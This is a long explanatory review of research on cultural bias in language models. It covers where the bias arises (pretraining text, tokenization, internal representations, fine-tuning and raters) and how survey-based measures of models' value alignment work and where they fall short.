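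Amat-Lefort and colleagues then modelled how the 1,343 users rated their trust in chatbots, the benefits they saw and their use of them. Users with high social status tended to give the most positive ratings, and those who were aged 25 to 44, religious, or married or partnered also tended to be more positive. Country accounted for only 4.2% to 6.1% of the variance. After adjusting for these characteristics, users in the UK and the United States were still more positive than those in continental Europe. This difference might reflect culture, but Amat-Lefort and colleagues point out that chatbots may simply work better in English.

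They conclude that demographics matter more than country. Country's small share of the variance doesn't establish this, because much of the rest may come from individual differences that neither country nor demographics capture. All seven countries are also Western, so their cultures probably differ less than those of China and the United States. And the model includes religious belief as a demographic trait, although many respondents in the global survey saw religion as central to their culture. Adjusting for religion may therefore remove part of the cultural effect the researchers wanted to isolate.

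The results from PRISM are more mixed. Respondents with graduate or professional degrees were 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Men were about 12 points less likely than others to ask for a helpful and friendly manner. Some regional differences were at least as large. People from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for such patterns without predicting them in advance, so some could be due to chance. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

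Institutions may matter too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a global study by Gillespie and colleagues in which institutional safeguards, perceived benefits and risks, and understanding of AI predicted trust better than gender, age or education. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a further analysis of the same 1,343 users, in which a sense of privacy was most closely tied to trust in the UK and the United States. The researchers suggest that people there have to judge privacy for themselves because they lack protection comparable to the European Union's data protection law. That could be true of Americans, but the UK kept a version of that law after leaving the EU.

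The same analysis suggests that people can want a chatbot for different reasons. Users who saw a chatbot as humanlike tended to trust it more in the UK and the United States, but not in Italy and Spain. In Italy and Spain, users trusted a chatbot less if they thought it made prejudiced assumptions or pushed a single viewpoint, a link not found in the other regions. Among users without a college degree, chatbot use was strongly related to perceived benefits but not significantly related to trust. Someone who can't afford a therapist, for example, may often use a chatbot without trusting it, so their frequent use would be a poor guide to what they want from it.

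### Wishes and real conversations

Most of this research measures wishes or general attitudes. Ge and colleagues described AI applications that did not exist, and van Liemt and colleagues asked about depictions in general. In the emotional support surveys, people who had used real chatbots rated them overall, not answer by answer. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured reactions to a conversation, but only on non-sensitive topics. None of these studies gave people an answer to a problem like the eldest child's and asked whether it suited their family.

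Someone who likes the idea of an AI with feelings may still be irritated when a real chatbot claims to be hurt. Another weakness of open questions, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge, is that people mention what is on their minds and may leave out what they take for granted. Few respondents will think to mention a wish that current chatbots already satisfy.

PRISM also contains conversations with language models, in which participants chose between answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of these responses contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. These are only a few cases, but they show how people who value truth can still prefer a false answer,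 because they don't notice the error or because they disagree about what is true.

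## How does a model come to carry the patterns of some cultures more than others?

Between pretraining and preference tuning, developers usually add *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. Early research mainly blamed pretraining for the cultural imbalance. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture when people asked in other languages about topics such as holidays and songs. They attributed this to the dominance of English in the training data. Later studies complicated this explanation by finding that some of the imbalance appears only during tuning, and that extra text in a language doesn't always help a model handle that language's local terms.

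### Where the text comes from

*Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an analysis of more than 1,800 AI datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative. The vast majority of the datasets came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of all tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process) or hours of recordings. The number of languages in public datasets has risen, but the relative representation of languages and regions has not significantly improved since 2013.

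Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, compare each language's share of a 2025 snapshot with its number of speakers. English makes up 44.8% of the snapshot. Japanese has 126 million speakers and makes up 5.2%, Hindi has 609 million and makes up 0.19%, and Hausa has 94 million and makes up about 0.003%.

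The total amount of text in a language can also hide an imbalance between the countries where it is spoken. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, labelled the places mentioned in a large collection of web pages. Among Spanish-language pages with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. As the team added languages to a dataset, the range of places widened but the share of cultural content stopped growing. Translating existing text does not widen the range, because a mathematics problem about an American baseball game keeps its American setting in Swahili.

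Who writes the text matters as well as how much there is. Peters and colleagues point out that outsiders write more of the available text about some groups than members do. If outsiders use the phrase "Black women" more often than Black women do when writing about their own lives, a model told to answer as a Black woman will tend to reproduce the outsiders' description.

These gaps match gaps in what models know. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) reports that models did worse on everyday knowledge about countries with less pretraining text, and that they couldn't access some knowledge in other languages that they could access in English. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) found that newer models also do better on knowledge that exists in English. On 108 questions based on Japanese-language knowledge, automatic marking counted 79 of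 GPT-5's answers and 101 of Qwen3-235B's as wrong. A manual check confirmed most of these errors but found that some of the answers were correct. The comparison between languages is less certain, because facts that nobody has written up in English may be more obscure.

### What writers leave out

People rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so even a balanced collection of text would omit parts of a culture. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) used the words "this" and "that" to look for such an omission. Participants imagined two people facing each other across a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and a third in the middle. One person said, "Eat that plate of fruit", and participants had to work out which plates remained.

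English speakers consistently distinguished "this" from "that" when they imagined themselves speaking. When the other person spoke, about a third still judged distance from their own side of the table. Chinese speakers easily took the other person's perspective but split about evenly over which plate the Chinese word for "that" referred to. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max, did not show this difference between the two languages and did not reliably distinguish "this" from "that".

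The researchers attribute this to text seldom spelling out how easily a speaker can reach an object. That is plausible, but they did not train a model on text that does. Although the study had 320 participants, only 40 speakers of each language answered the version that used "this" and "that" without pronouns such as "my", so the contrast found among human speakers is also less firmly established than it may seem from the total.

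### Local words with two meanings

In Arabic text, a model may fail to recognize *makloube*, a rice dish, as food because the word also means "flipped". The English spelling doesn't have this second meaning. Naous and Xu (2025) studied this problem in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, using 58,086 names of dishes, places, people and other things from Arab and Western culture. They put each name into the same sentences in Arabic and English and asked models to pick it out.

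In Arabic, the model Llama 3.3 70B identified Arab place names 81% of the time and Western ones 96% of the time. In English, it identified both at least 98% of the time. The model could therefore recognize the Arab places, but did so less reliably in Arabic. The gap was 14 percentage points for women's names but less than one point for food, so the *makloube* example illustrates the mechanism but does not represent the average dish well.

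The model's accuracy rose with how often a name appeared in a large web collection, but fell for names that appeared more than a million times. Many of these names are also ordinary Arabic words. Where a high percentage of a country's best-known place names had a second meaning, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Accuracy was near 90% on Western names, which Arabic writers spell out by sound and which rarely have a second meaning. Persian, Urdu and other languages written in Arabic script also add confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks like a Persian word for weight.

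The way models divide text into tokens makes this worse. Frequent strings of letters become single tokens, so a town and an everyday word with the same spelling can share a token. Models did worst on names that formed one token, and accuracy on these names dropped in models with very large Arabic vocabularies. A developer who adds Arabic text and vocabulary without addressing this problem could make some errors more common. Naous and Xu call the resulting preference for Western names a "perceived" bias because it comes partly from spelling, but Arabic speakers still get worse service.

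### Concepts close to English

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which it changes layer by layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *U* to score every possible next token, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities: *P* = softmax(*Uh*). Researchers can apply the same calculation to a vector from an earlier layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

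Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama-2, an older model whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest version, with 80 layers, such tasks went through three phases:

1. In layers 1 to 40, the logit lens found no recognizable answer in any language.
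2. In layers 41 to 70, the English word ("flower") was the most probable.
3. In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word overtook it.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. They reject the explanation that the model translates everything into English and back, because most of the information in the middle layers had little to do with choosing the next word.

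Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test to whole sentences and newer models. For each word a model generated, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared in its earlier layers. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four, which may explain its lower figure, but the models also differ in size and design.

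The logit lens only shows that English words are present. To test whether they influence the output, Schut and colleagues changed the vectors themselves. For example, subtracting the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" gives a direction that should push a sentence towards love when added to the model's internal state. The researchers made such directions for 72 target words in five languages. Directions made from English text steered the output most successfully, even when the model was writing in French or Mandarin.

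A model could represent "mother" with a concept close to the English word and still give advice that suits a family in Chengdu, so none of this shows that a model has English or American values. The risk of losing meaning is greater for ideas that English has no ordinary word for. The Chinese *xiao*, for example, combines care, respect and obedience towards parents, and a model that represented it mainly through the nearest English concepts might lose part of that meaning. Wendler and colleagues could not have detected such a loss, because they chose Chinese words that had a one-token English translation.

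They left the effect on behaviour to future research, and few studies have examined it. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) and *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) observe that research on culture usually tests a model's outputs without examining what happens inside it.

### Less culture in the tuning data

After pretraining, developers train models on much smaller collections of examples, many of them about mathematics and programming. Sahu and colleagues had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten datasets for cultural content, such as a festival, a custom or an opinion on national politics. They found cultural content in 65% of the web pages they sampled, but in only 12% of the prompts in Dolci, a collection for supervised fine-tuning. The figure was 18% for UltraFeedback, which developers use for preference tuning, and under 1% for OpenThoughts,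 which they use to train models to reason.

Subject matter explains part of the fall, since mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci sample and 89% of OpenThoughts. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88% of web pages to 49% of Dolci prompts and 36% of UltraFeedback prompts.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The team labelled entire web pages but only the prompts in the tuning data, and a whole page is more likely to mention something cultural, such as a festival, than a one-line request is. They also took 10,000 pages from each language other than English, so small languages count for far more in the 65% than they do in ordinary pretraining. In most languages, three people who labelled a subset agreed only weakly on what counted as cultural.

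Sahu and colleagues then tested whether the tuning data affect what a model can do. They fine-tuned a small model on a multilingual version of Dolci, with and without labels for each example's cultural content, place and subject. The labels raised accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, but lowered it by one point on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In a separate experiment, the team further trained an already fine-tuned model on only the cultural examples. This raised the NormAd score by only 0.2 points and reduced performance in mathematics by 5 points.

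The paper's best result came from labelling existing data, despite its subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". A low share of cultural examples may therefore matter less than whether a model learns when to apply them.

### Why do models talk about Japan so much?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture in 24 languages. The questions, such as which sacred texts people study, named no country, so the examples in the answers could come from anywhere. Another model then listed the countries in each answer.

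About two thirds of the answers mentioned a country where the language of the question is official. Excluding those countries, Japan was mentioned most often in five of the eight models and the United States in two, and they tied in one. In English, 27% of answers mentioned Japan and 19% the United States. But the claim in the title that *all* models are obsessed with Japan is too strong. Among the twelve countries in the paper's breakdown by language, Japan was the most mentioned foreign country in half of the languages and the United States in the other half.

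A model can mention Japan often and still answer questions about it poorly, as the results on Japanese questions in *WikiOriginQA* illustrate. Frequent mentions of Japan also don't bring a model's advice closer to Japanese values. A user in Lagos who asks about wedding customs and gets an example from Kyoto has received an irrelevant answer, whatever values it reflects.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight models before and after tuning, in English only, to find out when models start to mention some countries more than others. After tuning, every model mentioned India less and Japan more, with average mentions of Japan rising from 148 to 341.

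In the researchers' own counts, mentions of the United States rose in four models after tuning and fell in the other four, including all three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These counts don't support their statement that such mentions also rose sharply in all the model families. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310. The averages are also hard to compare, because the untuned models gave no usable answer to 243 questions on average, against 13 for the tuned ones. Among questions with a usable answer, Japan's share rose from 14% to 26%, while the United States' share fell from 28% to 26%.

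The open OLMo models allow a finer comparison because their developers also released the versions that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no later training stage.

| Answers mentioning Japan / the United States, out of 1,320 (Fernandez de Landa and colleagues) | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 64 / 97 | 130 / 520 | 163 / 566 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 61 / 216 | 361 / 390 | 221 / 368 |
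| OLMo-3 7B | 35 / 186 | 395 / 212 | 478 / 171 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 35 / 186 | 453 / 213 | 386 / 289 |

The largest shifts occur during supervised fine-tuning, when the smaller OLMo-2 moves towards the United States and the other models move mainly towards Japan. Prompt format could have caused some of the difference, since untuned models need a text to complete, while tuned ones are trained to answer questions. But when the researchers gave three of the tuned models the format meant for untuned ones, the leaning towards Japan, the United States and India largely remained.

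Nobody has yet shown why Japan benefits. Sahu and colleagues found that India was the most common location in the cultural prompts in Dolci, the fine-tuning data released with OLMo-3, so the prompts don't seem to favour Japan. They did not label the example answers, which still could.

Fine-tuning may also strengthen a leaning the model already has. Before tuning, the eight models mentioned Japan more often on average than any other listed country except the United States. A fine-tuned model learns to give one confident answer, and might settle on a country that is distinctive and well documented.

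If so, removing examples about Japan may do little. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo picks up in fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They filtered out the examples that seemed responsible and retrained the model, but this often had very little effect. They did not test which countries the model mentions.

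### Raters and guidelines

Suppose the raters in preference tuning compare two answers to the eldest child's question about the job abroad, one beginning with the child's ambitions and the other with the parents' needs. If most raters prefer the first, training makes similar answers more likely for every user, including those in communities with no raters. Raters usually follow guidelines from the developer, which can have the same effect if they define a helpful answer as one that encourages independence. In UltraFeedback the ratings come from AI models, so one model's leanings can pass to another without anyone choosing them. Tuning might also produce the uniform "helpful assistant" tone that Hu and colleagues describe.

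*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) measured how alignment tuning changed earlier models. The tuning created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but it also improved the models' abilities in several languages. A speaker of one of those languages might therefore have got a more capable model whose opinions were further from their own.

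In the OLMo models, supervised fine-tuning changed how often the models mentioned each country more than the later training stages did. The later stages had no consistent effect, and mentions of Japan, for example, rose in two models and fell in two. Counting mentions can't show whether a model's values changed, since an answer about a Japanese family can put either the child or the parents first. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would need to have people in two societies rate the same pairs of answers, then train otherwise identical models on each set of ratings.

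### Facts without connections

A model may contain many facts about individual countries without representing how those countries resemble one another. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a test of this from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. They recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer and used these probabilities to map which countries the model treated as similar.

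The *effective rank* of each map estimates how many distinct patterns it contains, and the *spectral gap ratio* measures how much countries overlap. Currency should show many patterns and little overlap, since most countries have their own currency. Food should show many patterns and considerable overlap, because countries share staples and cooking methods while keeping their own dishes. In the models, food looked like currency, with many patterns and little overlap. The researchers infer that models learn national dishes as isolated, stereotyped labels.

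The human data support this only indirectly. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they also placed national dishes near currency. But the ranking doesn't show which countries' cooking they considered similar, and those similarities are what the models are supposed to have missed.

Larger models did not reliably do better, and the version of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) outperformed the one with 70 billion. Newer, tuned models came closer to the human ranking than older ones did, so tuning may help with some kinds of cultural knowledge even if it narrows the choice of examples. But newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways. The test was in English and included no large commercial systems.

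The researchers also had six models recommend recipes to simulated users based on ten real people's breakfast habits. The Llama models, which had done well on the maps, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Seven of the ten people later rated a sample of the conversations and ranked the models much as the automated judge had, but they found the recipes repetitive and clichéd.

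### How strong is the evidence for each stage?

Most of the evidence on pretraining is correlational. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 24 languages. But languages with little web text differ in other ways too. Several, such as Assamese and Sundanese, are spoken mainly in one country, so a model has an obvious place to mention. A causal test would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages, which is expensive. Naous and Xu come closer to isolating a cause because they used the same names and sentences in two languages, but they did not retrain a model with a different way of dividing words into tokens.

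The steering experiment by Schut and colleagues intervened on models' internal representations, so it establishes that English-like representations affect which words a model produces, but not that they affect its values.

The evidence is strongest for supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the same model before and after this stage holds the pretraining text constant, so any change must come from the tuning or from prompt format. Researchers don't yet know which feature of the tuning is responsible, or whether the result holds outside English. The labelling experiment by Sahu and colleagues changes one feature at a time, but only in one small model. The influence of raters and guidelines is plausible but has the least direct support.

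The stages also depend on one another. If fine-tuning amplifies associations that a model learned in pretraining, a developer who balances only the fine-tuning examples may still get a skewed model. Balancing only the pretraining text might fail too, because fine-tuning can turn a small remaining preference into a default.

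## Whose values do model answers resemble, and can the measurements be trusted?

To find out whose values a model's answers reflect, researchers usually give the model an international survey and see which countries' people answer most like it. People also express values in conversation and everyday decisions, but *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) points out that these sources lack the wide coverage, common format and details about respondents needed to compare many countries.

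### From questionnaire to distance

The standard method has four steps:

1. Choose questions that large samples of people have answered in many countries, and average each country's answers.
2. Put the same questions to the model with the same answer options, usually several times or in several wordings.
3. Convert the model's answers to the scale used for the national averages.
4. Calculate how far the model is from each country.

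The best-known example is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024). It uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which converts answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. The questions cover topics such as happiness, trust, national pride, respect for authority, the importance of God, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.

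If a model is at the point (*a*, *b*) on the map and a country is at (*p*, *q*), the distance between them is

*d* = √((*a* − *p*)² + (*b* − *q*)²).

Suppose a model is at (2, 1). A country at (1.4, 0.2) differs from it by 0.6 on one axis and 0.8 on the other, so *d* = √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. A country at (−0.4, −0.8) differs by 2.4 and 1.8, so *d* = √(5.76 + 3.24) = 3. The model's answers are more like the first country's.

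The map's two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. A model's answers about God or abortion can therefore differ from a country's even when the two are close together on the map.

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on a map of 107 countries and territories by their survey answers. They told each model in English to answer as "an average human being", then repeated the questions with nine similar descriptions, such as "a world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only one description because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the others. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya.

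All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They differed more in how secular they were, with no trend over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular.

The researchers then tried *cultural prompting*, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named culture. Here, they told the model that it was born and living in a particular country.

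| Model (Tao and colleagues) | Average distance without cultural prompting | Average distance with it | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as someone from a given country, cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36. But it raised the distance for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Because GPT-4o's answers became much less Finnish when it was told to answer as a Finn, their closeness to Finnish answers without the prompt is poor evidence that it had learned what Finns value.

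### Language skill without cultural fit

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that handle a language well also reflect the values of its speakers. They used three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write down the replies. They named no country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions to give. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers checked whether the topics with the most support in the imagined surveys were also the most popular in real ones. The best models scored about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match.

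Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also had better cultural fit in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models had worse cultural fit. Each family had three models, so a single unusual model could change the result. But Rystrøm and colleagues added a third family, OLMo, in the version presented at a workshop later that year, and again found no consistent relationship.

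The lean towards the United States also depended on the language. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three were closer to American opinion, and in Portuguese, none were closer to American opinion than to opinion in Portugal and Brazil.

Some of the poor fit came from noise. When the researchers repeated a question, the models' answers varied more than repeated samples drawn from the human data. A model's consistency also predicted its cultural fit better than its language skill did. A model that supports a policy in one imagined survey and opposes it in the next can't match any country closely.

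### The pull of the middle

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, the questionnaire used to measure Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They told each model, in 20 languages, to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models' scores clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, regardless of country, while the real countries' scores were much further apart.

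A model that gives the same answer for every country can look well aligned with some of them without having adapted to them. For example, if four countries score 52, 45, 90 and 13 on individualism and a model answers 50, their average, for each one, it will be within 5 points of the first two.

| Invented country | Real score | Model's answer | Error | Country's distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
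| A | 52 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 13 | 50 | 37 | 37 |

The model treats A, B, C and D alike, although judging by error alone, it seems to handle A and B very well and C and D badly. In the real data, India had the smallest error, which Sukiennik and colleagues attribute to its position close to the global average.

They therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the model's error to get the *deviation ratio*. In the invented example, where the model never adapts, the ratio is 1 for every country. In the real data, the United States had the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India (1.02) and Spain (1.02). The other 15 countries were below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. For these 15, a model that ignored the instruction and always gave the global average would have had a smaller error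 than the real models.

The ratio also has a weakness, because even small errors make it large for average countries. If a model answered 60 for country A, its error of 8 would give a ratio of 0.25, while an error of 10 for country C would give a ratio of 4. The ratio is therefore more useful for detecting a model that doesn't adapt than for ranking countries.

Some of the clustering may also come from how the researchers rescaled the models' scores to run from 0 to 100. A scale that allows for extreme answers nobody gives will squeeze ordinary answers towards the middle, which could exaggerate how similar the models made the countries look.

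The study found that the Chinese models, like the American ones, gave answers closer to American values than to Chinese values. It found no sign that Chinese developers had given their models Chinese values.

### Countries are divided

Because national averages hide such divisions, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, a study presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, compared whole distributions of answers. They asked eight models what percentage to give each option, and scored each question as

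alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of options. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose half of a country strongly agrees with a statement (option 1) and half strongly disagrees (option 4), while the model always answers "agree" (option 2). The country's average is 2.5, half a step from the model's. Dividing by the longest possible distance, 3 steps, gives a misleadingly high score of 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. To match the country's answers, however, half of the model's answers would have to move one step and the other half two steps. *W* is therefore 1.5, and the alignment is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5.

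Liu and colleagues used 144 questions from the latest World Values Survey, which covered 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, at 0.86. They report results by country for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), followed by Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) were furthest away, and China was also among the six furthest.

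Opinions in different countries overlap a great deal, so these high scores need to be compared with a baseline. The researchers measured how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as this average for the United States and better for some other rich countries. It did worse for most countries, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, where its scores were high. The deviation ratios also show that a fixed global average would beat the model for most countries.

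Asking in the local language helped in more than 82% of the 240 comparisons, which covered ten countries and eight languages. The gains were modest. For China, the models' average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people raised it about as much, and doing both raised it to 0.859. The test excluded countries where people had answered the survey in several languages, such as Singapore, so the results may not apply to multilingual societies.

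The study also compared models with older surveys. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion from 2017–2022 better than opinion from 2005–2009 or 2010–2014. The researchers checked this only for countries that each model matched about as well as the baseline did, so the result may not hold for countries like Egypt.

Matching a distribution still doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. In the divided country above, a model that strongly agreed half the time and strongly disagreed half the time would score a perfect 1. But if it chose at random for each user, half of them would get the answer they reject.

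Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked at individuals instead. At Ghent University they compared ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who had answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They asked each question 20 times in English, matched the model's free reply to an option and took the most common result. A person's agreement with a model on one question is

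1 − |*p* − *m*| / *R*,

where *p* is the person's answer, *m* is the model's and *R* is the number of options. The researchers averaged this over all the questions that every model had answered.

Average agreement ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two highest-scoring models, Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the midpoint, which can raise a model's score regardless of its values. Opus's higher score therefore doesn't show that its values are more European. If people were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would be 2.7 points from them on average and score 0.75, while a model that always answered 9 would be 4.2 points away and score 0.62. That difference is almost as large as the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring models in the study.

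Differences between groups of people are more informative because both groups are compared with the same model's answers. Agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with an average gap of 0.09 across the ten models. It was also higher among people with more education and income, and lower among religious people. Protestants were 0.05 above Muslims, who had the lowest agreement of any social group. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups scored lower only because they chose more extreme answers, and found that this did not explain the main results.

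They then asked whether Sweden and Bulgaria differ only because their populations differ in characteristics such as education. Reweighting each country's sample so that all had a similar social make-up hardly reduced the gaps. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained together. Even together, country and social characteristics left more than half of the variation unexplained, so neither a user's country nor their social background is a good predictor of how well a model's answers will suit them.

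The result also depends on what counts as a value. When the researchers kept only the 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much success or tradition matters, country explained much less for most models. The full set includes gender equality, gay rights and the climate, topics that national politics and media may influence more.

### Estimates of other people's morals

The surveys so far mostly record what a model answers by default. A model can also be wrong about what others value, and *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, measured such errors. The researchers asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority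 and purity. They compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study.

The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Dolan reports that errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers found the same pattern when they surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and questioned the models in those languages, and again when they used a different theory of morality.

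Zewail and colleagues call these errors stereotypes, but they could also arise if a model gave all 48 countries much the same estimate. If Nigerians and Moroccans really rated moral concerns higher than Americans and Canadians did, that estimate would be too low for the first group and too high for the second. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking how much the models' estimates vary between countries.

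Answering habits may also affect the results. If people in some countries choose the top of a rating scale more readily, a model that doesn't reproduce this will seem to underrate their morals. The participants also answered online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries.

### Three assumptions behind the surveys

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether surveys can measure a model's cultural alignment. They identify three assumptions behind the method and test each on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

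*Stability* means that the result doesn't depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan and colleagues gave models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than human answers typically vary between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

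The researchers also looked for values that models might reveal indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models judged 600 of these pairs. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings greatly changed their preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on the researchers' measure) but barely changed their preferences about unequal power (0.015). Preferences also changed when the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This last test is weaker because a manager and a coach might reasonably want different things from a letter.

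*Extrapolation* means that fit on a few issues predicts fit on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did hardly better than chance, both with the human data and with the models' answers. The problem therefore lies partly in culture itself, since you can't tell how a country's people feel about indulgence from how they feel about authority. This weakens any general verdict based on ten questions, including those drawn from the map that Tao and colleagues used.

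*Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model take on a particular culture's views. Using survey data from 15 countries, Khan and colleagues compared the average distance between models and people with that between people of different countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models were 6.14 times as far from the people as the people were from one another. With a prompt that software had optimized on real survey answers, they were still 1.94 times as far. On average, the answers of people in another country would have been a better guide to how Nigerians would answer than those of a model playing a Nigerian.

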